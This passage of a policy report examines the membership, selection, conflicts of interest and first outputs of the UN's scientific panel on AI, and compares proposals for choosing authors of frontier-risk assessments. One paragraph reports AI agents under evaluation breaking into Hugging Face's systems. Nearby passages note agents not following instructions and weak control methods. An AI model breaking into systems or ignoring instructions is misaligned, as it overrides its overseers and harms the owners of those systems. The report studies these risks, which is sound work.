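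| Asia-Pacific | Maria Ressa | Philippines | Philippines, United States | Media | Society and governance |
| Asia-Pacific | Haitao Song | China | Not stated | Not stated | Society and governance |
| Asia-Pacific | Leslie Teo | Singapore | Singapore | Public research | Generative AI or safety |
| Asia-Pacific | Jian Wang | China | China | Public research | Applied AI |
| Eastern Europe | Aleksandra Korolova | Latvia | United States | University | Society and governance |
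| Eastern Europe | Andrei Neznamov | Russia | Russia | Company (Sberbank) | Society and governance |
| Eastern Europe | Piotr Sankowski | Poland | Poland | University | AI and computing |
| Latin America and Caribbean | Loreto Bravo | Chile | Chile | University | AI and computing |
| Latin America and Caribbean | Carlos Coello Coello | Mexico | Not stated | Not stated | AI and computing |
| Latin America and Caribbean | Teresa Ludermir | Brazil | Brazil | University | AI and computing |
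| Latin America and Caribbean | Alvitta Ottley | Saint Kitts and Nevis | United States | University | Human–AI interaction |
| West | Joëlle Barral | France | France | Company (Google DeepMind) | Applied AI |
| West | Yoshua Bengio | Canada | Canada | University | Generative AI or safety |
| West | Mark Coeckelbergh | Belgium | Austria | University | Society and governance |
| West | Melahat Bilge Demirköz | Türkiye | Türkiye | University | Applied AI |
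| West | Anna Korhonen | Finland | United Kingdom | University | AI and computing |
| West | Vipin Kumar | United States | United States | University | Applied AI |
| West | Sonia Livingstone | United Kingdom | United Kingdom | University | Society and governance |
| West | Qinghua Lu | Australia | Australia | Public research | Generative AI or safety |
| West | Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Not stated | Company (Meta) | Generative AI or safety |
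| West | Román Orús | Spain | Spain | Company (Multiverse Computing) | Applied AI |
| West | Martha Palmer | United States | United States | University | AI and computing |
| West | Johanna Pirker | Austria | Germany, Austria | University | AI and computing |
| West | Lior Rokach | Israel | Israel | University | Applied AI |
| West | Silvio Savarese | Italy | United States | Company (Salesforce) | Generative AI or safety |
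| West | Bernhard Schölkopf | Germany | Germany, Switzerland | University | AI and computing |

Nineteen of the 40 members are women. The members have 37 nationalities, far more than the minimum of 20 under the limit of two members per nationality. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members.

### Nationality and workplace

The members' workplaces are less widely spread than their nationalities. The next table includes Ressa under the Philippines, though she also teaches at Columbia University in New York.

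| UN regional group | Members by nationality | Members by workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 3 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 7 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 2 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4 | 2 |
| West | 15 | 21 |
| Not stated | 0 | 5 |

An equal split of seats among the groups, as the zero draft proposed for its advisers, would have given each group eight. By nationality, Africa got eight, while Latin America and the Caribbean got half that number and the West nearly double. Only three of the eight Africans clearly work in Africa. Four others work in Europe or North America, though one of them, Bissyandé, also co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso.

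Eleven of the 35 members with a known workplace work mainly outside their own country. Seven members work in the United States, more than in any other country, but only two of them count as American. Dieng and Korolova, for example, both work at Princeton but count as Senegalese and Latvian respectively. They also reach Princeton's limit of two members, so the selectors could not have added another Princeton researcher of any nationality.

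People outside the UN also classify the members differently. El-Assady appears under Egypt in the official list, but the European research network ELLIS (2026) named her as one of four ELLIS researchers who would bring "European AI expertise" to the panel. Both descriptions are reasonable, since she is Egyptian and works in Zurich.

Even judged by where its members work, the panel is more geographically varied than the group that wrote the first full International AI Safety Report. Among UN members whose workplace is known, about 57 per cent work in Europe or North America, compared with 90 per cent of that report's writers.

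### How many work on frontier AI?

Judging by their biographies, three members work mainly on the safety of advanced AI. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer AI. Lu contributes to national and international safety efforts, and Nickel leads research at Meta on the alignment and governance of frontier AI. The total rises to five if it includes Savarese and Teo, who mainly develop generative AI. None of the forty members lists a job at OpenAI, Anthropic or a national AI safety institute.

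This is probably an undercount, because the biographies are only two or three sentences long. Schölkopf studies machine learning and causal inference, and Ravindran works on deep reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. Both could judge much of the research on frontier models. But few members appear to have the experience needed to check whether a laboratory has properly tested a model for dangerous abilities. The three safety specialists are too few to fill any one of the panel's seven working groups.

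The UN wanted the panel to cover more than safety. Guterres told the members at their first meeting that their mandate was "intentionally broad" and ranged from frontier systems to effects already visible in society, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. Livingstone's knowledge of children's rights online counts as expertise under that mandate, even if she has never tested a frontier model.

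### The vote in the General Assembly

Guterres sent his list to the Assembly on 4 February 2026. Eight days later the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of its 193 member states did not vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarises what governments said at the meeting.

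The American representative expressed a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted". She called the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN forum where the panel presents its reports, a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The UN's summary of the meeting does not include the complaint about a "nontransparent" choice, which the Inquirer attributed to an American official.

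These objections are separate. Publishing the selectors' scores and reasons would answer the complaint about secrecy, but changing the members would not satisfy a government that thinks the UN should not have such a panel. The United States already had two citizens on the list, the most any country could have.

Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Neznamov. Ukraine's representative described him as Russia's nominee and thought his links with Russian institutions, including a management post at a leading state-owned bank, raised conflict-of-interest concerns. Neznamov's official biography confirms that he is a managing director at Sberbank and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. The Assembly voted on all forty names together, so Ukraine couldn't vote against him alone. It abstained and joined an EU statement welcoming the panel.

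Most developing countries that spoke were satisfied with the geographical balance. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, recognised Guterres's efforts to ensure "broad geographical representation" and regretted that anyone had called a vote. Mexico praised the mix of disciplines, regions and levels of technological development. Two G77 members, Paraguay and Tunisia, did not vote in favour, and the UN's summary does not give their reasons.

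China and Iran spoke more about the panel's future work. China wanted the panel to treat helping countries build their own AI abilities as a "core issue", and Iran wanted developing countries' voices to be heard. A balanced membership will not satisfy either government if the panel's reports neglect these concerns.

Members serve in a personal capacity, but some newspapers treated their places as national seats. Yeni Şafak announced Demirköz's appointment under the headline *UN establishes global AI scientific panel; US votes no, Türkiye secures seat* (2026). This headline might well make Turkish readers more interested in the panel, but it could also lead them to expect Demirköz to defend Türkiye's interests, which her appointment does not allow.

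The members first met online on 3 March and elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs, satisfying the requirement for one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Ressa, who co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, works on disinformation and press freedom. Bengio is a machine learning researcher. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so similar findings from the two assessments would confirm each other less strongly than if the assessments had different leaders.

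### Employers, funders and conflicts of interest

Guterres promised at a press conference on 4 February that members would be "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to a United Nations transcript. Seven members work for companies. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, counts four whose main jobs are at big American technology firms, and these appear to be Barral, Nickel, Savarese and Tadesse. None of them is American, so the nationality limit does not restrict the influence of American companies. The affiliation limit allows two people from each company.

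Other members have business ties that don't appear in a count of main employers. Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI, Sankowski co-founded MIM Solutions, and Alhanai is a founding partner of an AI services firm. Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business, although he now directs a research laboratory. Outsiders would need to know members' current financial interests to judge whether anyone is biased, because these ties alone don't show it.

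Excluding all seven company employees would have cut the number of Africans on the panel from eight to six and the number of Eastern Europeans from three to two. It would also have removed two of the five members who work mainly on generative AI or safety. The members from Google DeepMind and Meta may understand frontier systems better than most academics do, and company employees can explain to colleagues how their company trains a model even when the details are not in a paper.

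IARC lets industry scientists join the discussion but not evaluate the evidence, an arrangement that would have kept some of that knowledge. The UN resolution has no such role, and its disclosure rule does not stop a Meta employee from drafting a passage about Meta.

The panel's funding has also been criticised. When a journalist asked Guterres in February how the UN, which was short of money, would support the panel, he replied that there were "a lot of possibilities of finding funding". The preliminary report later named the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors. Tucker and colleagues object that it did not say how much each had given, and argue that naming donors doesn't manage their influence.

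Ahmed (2026), investigating for the British news outlet Byline Times, made a stronger allegation on 25 September in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*. He reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose work it assesses. He also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, which could mean that it admitted an actual conflict or only that there were interests it needed to manage.

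No other news outlet appears to have confirmed the investigation, so it is best treated as an allegation for now. Even if the ties are as close as Ahmed reports, they would not by themselves show that a donor changed a finding. Published declarations like IARC's would let readers check how close the ties are.

### What the preliminary report said about frontier risk

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had only four months between its first meeting and its *Preliminary Report* of 1 July 2026. The report's central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also warned that governments need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late.

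Much of the warning concerned AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, the panel found that scientists could not guarantee that agents would follow instructions, and that cases of agents breaking them were accumulating. It expected agents to complete programming tasks that take people days or weeks, and found that reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems were lacking. Bengio added that scientists could not rule out that more capable AI would cause "catastrophic harm", on its own or through malicious users.

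The panel's seven subject areas also included health, education and agriculture, the economy, human rights, and culture and child safety. It described earlier detection of breast cancer as one benefit of AI, and linked chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. Although few of its members specialise in frontier safety, the panel made frontier risk prominent while still covering the subjects that most of them know best.

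The report also showed how concentrated AI development is. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. Citizens of those two countries hold four of the panel's forty seats. If seats had matched the distribution of computing power, most governments would hardly have accepted the panel as fair.

### How critics and governments responded

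Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, welcomed the panel's range of disciplines and regions. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) contrasted the panel with the previous month's G7 meeting, where heads of state and technology executives took part while the rest of the world looked on. She also said that rigour was not enough and that scientists needed to publish, debate and revise their findings.

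Some critics thought the panel had focused too much on what AI might do and too little on the people who build it. Tech Policy Press's *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* traced the report's definition of AI to Bengio's concern with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. It argued that such warnings give companies free advertising. The definition alone can't show that Bengio imposed his view on 39 colleagues, but the criticism shows that some readers judge the report by who led it.

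Another objection was that the panel did not take its own warning about concentration far enough. The panel cautioned in its report that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services could lose practical control over standards and safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* pointed out that domestic data centres may still depend on Nvidia's chips and Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. It said the panel proposed a UN-supported Global AI Fund in response. If that is right, the panel came close to recommending a policy, which its mandate rules out.

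The report's evidence from companies also drew criticism. flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on a personal blog, traced the report's claims about the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to two Anthropic pages and a blog post by Mozilla, a participant in Anthropic's own security project. The claims took up only one box in the report, but the weakness would be serious, because three sources with an interest in the same project can't independently confirm them. Choosing authors from more regions wouldn't solve the problem, because they would have had to use the same published evidence.

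Governments had only five days to read the report before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. The full text was available in English and French, and the executive summary in all six official UN languages. In their public remarks from these weeks, officials said more about their hopes for the panel than about its findings. The European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) congratulated the co-chairs on 19 June and looked forward to the report, which had not yet appeared. Egriselda López of El Salvador, who co-chaired the Dialogue, told UN News (2026) that the gap in AI between countries was "real" and that some still struggled with internet connections and public infrastructure. Neither remark shows whether a government accepted the panel's assessment of frontier risk.

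The panel returned to that risk in September in its first thematic brief, a shorter assessment of a single issue. The brief examined how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said the incident had combined three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty as a sign that the systems would stay controllable.

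The announcement quoted two members, Bengio and Lu, both among the panel's three safety specialists. The brief came out as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were meeting in New York. Oweke had noted in June that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. A quick brief on a technical incident therefore depends more on the judgement of the few members who know the subject well.

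The brief also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. If governments accept that, the United States will find it harder to maintain its objection, because it had named international peace and security as one of the UN's proper tasks.

The panel's first comprehensive report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Guterres will have left office by then. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) wrote on 11 November, in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, that his departure came at a critical moment for AI governance. If the UN keeps the same rule, a different Secretary-General will recommend the next forty members.

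## What selection rules have been proposed for assessing frontier AI risk?

Choosing authors for a report on frontier AI is hard because the research changes within months, a few companies hold much of the evidence, and most of the specialists work in a handful of countries. A report that took as long as an IPCC assessment would describe systems that few people still used.

The field is also young. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of papers from AI research venues, counted 34 papers on AI safety in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a rise from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of all papers. Requiring ten years of publications on AI safety would exclude most of the people now working on it.

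Since 2023, researchers, company heads and campaigners have proposed various ways to choose authors for assessments of frontier AI risk. Most specify who should be in charge but not how many seats each region should get.

### Where the specialists work

Estimates of where people do AI safety research depend on what counts as safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University uses a very broad definition that includes security and related concerns. For each country, it counts English-language articles with at least one author at an organisation there. The table shows the results for 2019 to 2024. "Highly cited" means roughly the top tenth of articles by citations.

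| Country | Share of AI safety articles | Share of highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% | 30% |
| China | 12% | 16% |
| Germany | 5% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 4% | 6% |
| India | 4% | 2% |
| Canada | 3% | 4% |
| Australia | 2% | 4% |

The true shares are probably higher, because some articles lack information about where their authors work. China's share also leaves out articles published only in Chinese. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, an earlier edition of the count, put the United States' share at 30 per cent of all articles for 2018 to 2023, or about 13,500 articles. That is more than the 11,829 in the later edition, which covers a busier period. The data or the method must have changed, so the two editions do not show an American decline.

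India's output grew by 1,481 per cent between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66 per cent for the United States. Indian articles average 13 citations and American ones 48, but many of the Indian articles are recent and have had less time to be cited. Ranking candidates by citations would therefore tend to miss people from the countries where the field is growing fastest.

ETO's definition is too broad to identify experts on frontier AI. Under it, the ten companies with the most safety articles include Bosch, a German engineering firm known for car parts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to identifying these experts. It is a Delphi study, which asks experts for their judgements over several rounds. Almost all of its 272 experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and 85 per cent had produced three or more substantial works on it.

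Of the 211 experts whose region the study lists, 43 per cent were in North America, 36 per cent in Europe and 8 per cent in Asia. Three were in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were in Africa. Other organisers might have reached different people. But if the International AI Safety Report had drawn its 30 writers at random from this group, about 24 would have worked in Europe or North America, compared with 27 in the January 2025 edition.

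Research on bias in AI is geographically concentrated, as is research on advanced systems. *Whose fairness?* (2026) examined papers on AI bias and found that 337 of them (48.7 per cent) had a first author in the United States, compared with 51 in China, 47 in the United Kingdom and 20 in India. Adding chapters on social harms to an assessment would therefore not necessarily draw experts from a wider range of countries, although 20 Indian papers are plenty for a team that needs one or two Indian authors. Research topics also varied somewhat by country, so selecting authors from different countries may change the team's expertise.

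Selectors who search the literature will also find different people depending on where they look. *Whose Safety?* identified 254 papers on racial harm, and more than half appeared at three small conferences on ethics and fairness. The four machine learning venues where most safety research appears published only 30. Even if its members came from many countries, a team recruited from those four venues could be excellent at model testing but include nobody who has studied racism in AI systems.

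### A panel led by scientists

Early proposals borrowed from existing bodies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) described a Commission on Frontier AI that would bring experts together to assess subjects such as dangerous capabilities and the distribution of benefits. The paper named the IPCC, IPBES and the panel that assesses the ozone layer as possible models.

In October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) called for a panel with experts firmly in charge in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. The seven signatories included DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Their panel would assess what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and what risks follow, and would leave all other AI questions to other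 bodies.

The proposed panel should include experts from around the world and draw "world-class talent" from companies, universities, governments and civil society. The proposal sets no regional quotas and no limit on members from one country. Suleyman and Schmidt wrote in the *Financial Times* that computer scientists and researchers should staff and lead the panel "rather than political appointees or diplomats" (*We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023)).

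The proposal argues that a body that neither does its own research nor proposes policy could avoid conflicts of interest. It calls for geographical breadth so that governments and companies everywhere will trust the results. It does not mention the other reason for breadth, that people from different places may know different things.

Despite the comparison with the IPCC, IPAIS would have lacked most of the roles that governments have in the IPCC's reports, such as nominating authors and approving the summary. Suleyman and colleagues wanted to keep the panel as separate from politics as possible, and they listed "broad international buy-in" as an issue for further discussion. An expert panel might earn that support through good work, but they did not explain what would happen if it didn't.

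The panel was supposed to be free of commercial bias, but it would also recruit from the private sector and protect companies' intellectual property so that they felt comfortable sharing detailed information. The published summary has no rule to stop employees from judging their own employer's model. IARC's practice suggests that the panel could add such a rule without losing access to companies' knowledge.

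### Two reports

Pouget and colleagues thought that no single body could be fast, technically deep and politically inclusive at once, so they proposed dividing the work between two. The United Nations would run a broad assessment of AI's risks and benefits over several years, with governments as closely involved as they are at the IPCC. A separate body would publish a report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI alone, and an international group of independent academics would have editorial control of that report.

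Bargaining by governments is a particular risk where the science is uncertain, and nobody can measure the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Governments might endorse the annual report's questions, but the academics would answer them and could include forecasts and scenarios that delegates would struggle to agree on.

The plan gives no numbers for choosing the academics. Pouget and colleagues wanted more global inclusion than the British-led report had achieved, and much of that would depend on who hosted the new one. They gave three possible hosts provisional ratings:

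| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness to disputes | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

No candidate was strong on both competence and inclusiveness. The safety institutes had attracted people who could test advanced models, but only ten countries and the EU had committed to founding one. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific organisations, had members all over the world but had only recently expanded its work on AI.

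Having two reports may leave poorer countries out of the one on frontier risk. They would have a say in the slow UN assessment, but academics from a few rich countries would write the faster report on the most dangerous systems. Pouget and colleagues raised part of this concern, warning that if the UN used the independent report as its only source on advanced AI, some member states might feel excluded and reject the UN's report as well.

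As remedies, they proposed that the two bodies share advisers, experts or staff, observe each other's meetings and hold joint events. These measures would help countries that already have specialists to send, but a ministry with one official for all of AI would still have to follow two processes. Danish (2026), in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, reports a similar problem in AI governance generally, where discussions take place in many overlapping forums and the outcomes have sometimes marginalised developing countries' priorities.

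Two reports now exist, though not quite as Pouget and colleagues planned. The UN AI panel's findings need no government approval, so the panel is closer to the independent body than to the IPCC. It also covers frontier risk, so members from Uganda and Brazil help assess it. The objection applies more to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda nominated members of its advisory panel, but those members did not draft the report.

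Even Pouget and colleagues thought that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most workable.

### A council of states above a committee of experts

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, April 2025) proposes combining both functions in one UN body. Trager had also worked on the two-report plan. The proposal is the most detailed of the group and has three levels.

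The General Assembly would elect the top body, an Advisory Council of forty member states, for three years. One option was to reserve three or four seats for each region and open the rest to general election. With the UN's five regional groups, that would reserve 15 to 20 seats and leave 20 to 25 open. By custom, the council would always include the leading AI countries, because a panel without them would lose credibility. The researchers took the idea partly from civil aviation, where a council of 36 states appoints the technical commission.

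Below the council, an Expert Committee of 15 to 20 people would draft the annual report. The UN's digital technology office would take open applications and propose a list of members for the council to approve. Some seats would be tied to a specific role, such as leading the work on AI risk, so applicants would know in advance what expertise and how much time the role required.

The Expert Committee would then appoint 15 to 20 outside experts to each of four working groups, covering capabilities and risks, effects on the economy and society, access to AI, and sustainable development. Morse and colleagues wanted a balance of regions, disciplines and genders "across the working groups as a whole", but did not require it within each group.

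The council could change the experts' text only by a two-thirds vote, or 27 of the 40 states. Suppose the experts write that developers cannot yet control autonomous agents reliably, and a government whose companies sell such agents wants a milder sentence. It would need the votes of 26 other states to change the finding, and without them it could only add a footnote recording its dissent.

Approval of the whole report would also need a two-thirds vote if the council failed to reach consensus, so fourteen states voting together could hold it up. But they could not suppress everything, because the working groups would already have published their own drafts.

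Another weakness is the link with existing institutions. Morse and colleagues suggested the British AI Safety Institute as vice-chair of the group on capabilities and risks because it had helped to produce the International AI Safety Report. But the institute belongs to the British government, so Britain would have had an institutional role in the group whose findings rich countries are most often suspected of controlling. Yet the rules kept government employees off the committee above that group.

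### Who may write, and who may object

Morse and colleagues would bar current employees of industry or government from the Expert Committee, along with anyone who earns significant sums consulting for them. Former employees could still serve. In the Delphi study, 51 of the 227 experts with a listed employer (22 per cent) worked for a company or a government, but only nine of them worked for a frontier AI company. A strict rule would therefore leave most of that pool eligible while excluding many of the people with inside knowledge of the newest systems.

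The rule's effect on regional balance would depend on its wording. Professors at public universities are state employees in many countries, and in some poorer countries the government pays for most research. If the UN counted all of these researchers as tied to government, the rule would cut the number of candidates most sharply where there are already few.

The working groups would be more open. Each could include up to three people with ties to industry or civil society, as long as they had suitable expertise. Across the four groups, that is at most twelve people out of 60 to 80. The limit covers both kinds of tie, so experts from a human rights organisation would compete with experts from Google and Microsoft for the same three places in each group.

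The main proposals treat company employees quite differently:

| Proposal | Can company employees write the report? | How else would companies contribute? |
|---|---|---|
| Suleyman and colleagues | Yes, the panel would recruit from companies | By sharing detailed information, with their intellectual property protected |
| Pouget and colleagues, annual report | Independent academics would control the text | Through trusted intermediaries that could filter and anonymise company data |
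| Morse and colleagues | Not on the Expert Committee; up to three people per working group | Through an industry advisory council |
| Global Digital Justice Forum | No | Through consultation on clearly defined terms |

The proposal in the last row comes from a group of civil society organisations that includes IT for Change in India, Derechos Digitales in Latin America and Media Monitoring Africa. According to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*, the group wanted the UN to exclude industry-backed actors from its panel. It also asked for funding arrangements that would prevent donors from shaping the agenda and allow people from under-resourced regions to take part fairly.

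A complete ban is simple to enforce and easy to explain to the public, but it makes the authors depend on whatever companies choose to publish. The intermediaries that Pouget and colleagues proposed might solve this without giving a company employee a seat, although somebody would have to persuade or compel companies to hand over unfavourable results. Three industry-linked experts in a group of fifteen could explain how a laboratory ran a test, but they could also argue for a more favourable interpretation of the results.

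The 2025 proposal would use footnotes to let people object without giving them a veto. Any state on the council could add one. The industry and civil society councils could do so only if all their members agreed, which would stop a single company from attaching its own defence to a finding. The Expert Committee would work by consensus and try to include every credible position in the text.

This arrangement protects dissenting governments better than dissenting authors. An expert who was the only African on the committee would have to persuade colleagues that a dissenting position was credible, while a state on the council could publish its dissent without persuading anyone. Giving authors the same right to add footnotes would remove this imbalance, but readers might still mistake a government's footnote for a scientific objection.

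### Open nominations and published reasons

Some proposals focus on the selection procedure. In *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference*, Dignum, Dignum and colleagues (2025), who work with the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, recommended a UN panel of 35 to 50 experts. Candidates could nominate themselves or be nominated by states, professional bodies or scientific societies. The selectors would publish their criteria and justify their choices, and an independent ethics committee would oversee the process and handle conflicts of interest.

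The panel would draw on "developed and emerging AI research communities". Under that wording, a country with no AI researchers would have no automatic claim to a seat. The UN would replace a quarter or half of the members every two to four years to mix experience with new perspectives.

The UN also used an open call, but published no reasons for individual choices. If the selectors had to say they chose one candidate for her work on testing models and another for his knowledge of African languages, readers could judge whether these reasons were plausible. Comparing candidates by name would embarrass the unsuccessful ones, so the selectors would do better to give reasons only for the people they chose.

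*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes giving the task to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. It uses the IPCC's procedure as a guide and includes a spread of institutions among its selection criteria. This criterion makes sense for AI because experts from ten countries might work for only three employers.

A conference such as NeurIPS can reach technical researchers quickly, but it has no member governments. The same proposal attributes the IPCC's credibility partly to governments' role in choosing experts and setting the scope, so NeurIPS would have to build a similar relationship with governments. It would also need to look well beyond its own participants for people who study social harms.

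### Proposals from 2026

By 2026 the UN had appointed its panel, and new proposals were more about its work than its membership. Danish, of the South Centre, a research organisation that developing countries set up in Geneva, asked the panel to map the forums that discuss AI safety, record who takes part and check whether the forums represent the Global South's priorities. Danish also asked the panel to press for money and training so that developing countries can participate properly.

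Selectors can't correct absences that haven't been counted, so this would give them evidence they now lack, though it isn't a rule for allocating seats. Danish also wants the panel to study how access to frontier models is changing. Researchers need to use a model to learn how to test it, so wider access today would give selectors more candidates in a few years.

Narayanan and Danish (2026), in *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact*, want the various AI processes to fit together and to include people from the Global South fairly. They cite the AI summit in India as an example of how developing countries' priorities can enter global discussions. Their approach would make it harder to treat frontier risk as a separate subject for rich countries.

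Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, by a former employee of the International Atomic Energy Agency, is more sceptical. The writer recalls directors and senior officials from developing countries that had few scientific institutions in the field, and fears that the UN AI panel will repeat the pattern. This is one person's recollection, but it matches what Indian climate researchers said in the 1990s about the lack of support at home. These accounts are a poor reason to withhold seats from developing countries, but they do support funding research there as well.

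Governments could also contribute regional knowledge without having an author on the team. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, by Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University, describes one option in which national bodies assess AI risks at home and report to the UN, as countries already do for epidemics. National bodies know their own laws and conditions, but their reports may arrive late or vary in quality, and countries with the fewest specialists would struggle most to write them.

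In September, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) described a workshop whose participants liked the way the IPCC compares several independently built models, but worried that developers and their governments would press a similar AI body to understate the risks. The body would need protection from that pressure without losing "the legitimacy that comes from broad participation", and the participants proposed no rule for allocating seats that would achieve both. One modest step would be to choose authors who use different risk models, since two specialists from different continents may rely on the same one.

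### Three rules and an invented pool

A made-up example illustrates the drawbacks of some of these choices. Suppose a panel needs forty members. Of the qualified candidates, 40 per cent come from the United States, 15 per cent from China, 10 per cent from the United Kingdom, 25 per cent from other rich countries and 10 per cent from the rest of the world. Assume that everyone works in their country of citizenship and that ability is distributed the same way within each group.

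One rule gives each group seats in proportion to its number of candidates. Another allows at most two members from any country, as the United Nations does for its AI panel. A third reserves 22 seats, just over half, for the rest of the world and divides the remaining seats proportionally.

| | United States | China | United Kingdom | Other rich countries | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
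| Candidates in a pool of 100 | 40 | 15 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| Candidates in a pool of 2,000 | 800 | 300 | 200 | 500 | 200 |
| Seats in proportion | 16 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Seats with at most two per country | 2 | 2 | 2 | 24 | 10 |
| Seats with 22 reserved | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 22 |

Under the two-per-country limit, the first three countries get six seats in total. In the table, the remaining 34 go to the last two groups in proportion to how many candidates each has.

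In a pool of 100, the last two groups have 35 candidates for those 34 seats. The selectors must accept all but one of them, however weak, while turning away 38 of the 40 Americans. If one country supplied four of the 35, the limit would exclude two of them, leaving only 33 candidates for the 34 seats. With proportional seats, the selectors could have taken the best two in five from every group.

In a pool of 2,000, the same two groups have 700 candidates, and the selectors can take the best 34, or about one in twenty. With proportional seats, they could take the best one in fifty from every group. The limit therefore still excludes some outstanding Americans, but it doesn't force the selectors to choose anyone weak, and it reduces the panel's expertise only when there are few qualified people.

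The limit also guarantees poorer countries seats only when the pool is small, which is when the panel most needs to be selective. In the large pool, the other rich countries have 500 candidates and could fill all 34 seats, as long as those candidates come from at least 17 countries. In the small pool, they have only 25, so at least nine seats must go to the rest of the world.

Reserving 22 seats for candidates from the rest of the world also guarantees them places when the pool is large. If 200 of 2,000 candidates came from there, the selectors could choose the best 22, or about one in nine. If only ten of 100 candidates did, twelve seats would stay empty unless the selectors lowered the standard.

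Real candidate pools are harder to count, and the UN hasn't published how many of its applicants were well qualified. A panel that covers health, education and the economy as well as frontier systems may well have hundreds of well-qualified applicants or more. Far fewer people have tested frontier models for dangerous abilities, and a two-per-country limit could seriously weaken a team drawn only from them.

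One way to adjust for this is to balance regions across several working groups, as Morse and colleagues suggested. For example, a panel might have four groups of twenty people, with 32 of the 80 from developing countries. The group on capabilities and risks could include two of the 32, and each of the other groups ten. This would keep specialists in the group where they are scarce, and the panel would still be 40 per cent from developing countries overall. But those countries would have almost no part in assessing frontier risk, which is also the objection to two separate reports. A minimum of four or five for each group would prevent that, and the organisers would need to find only two or three additional qualified people for the group on risk.
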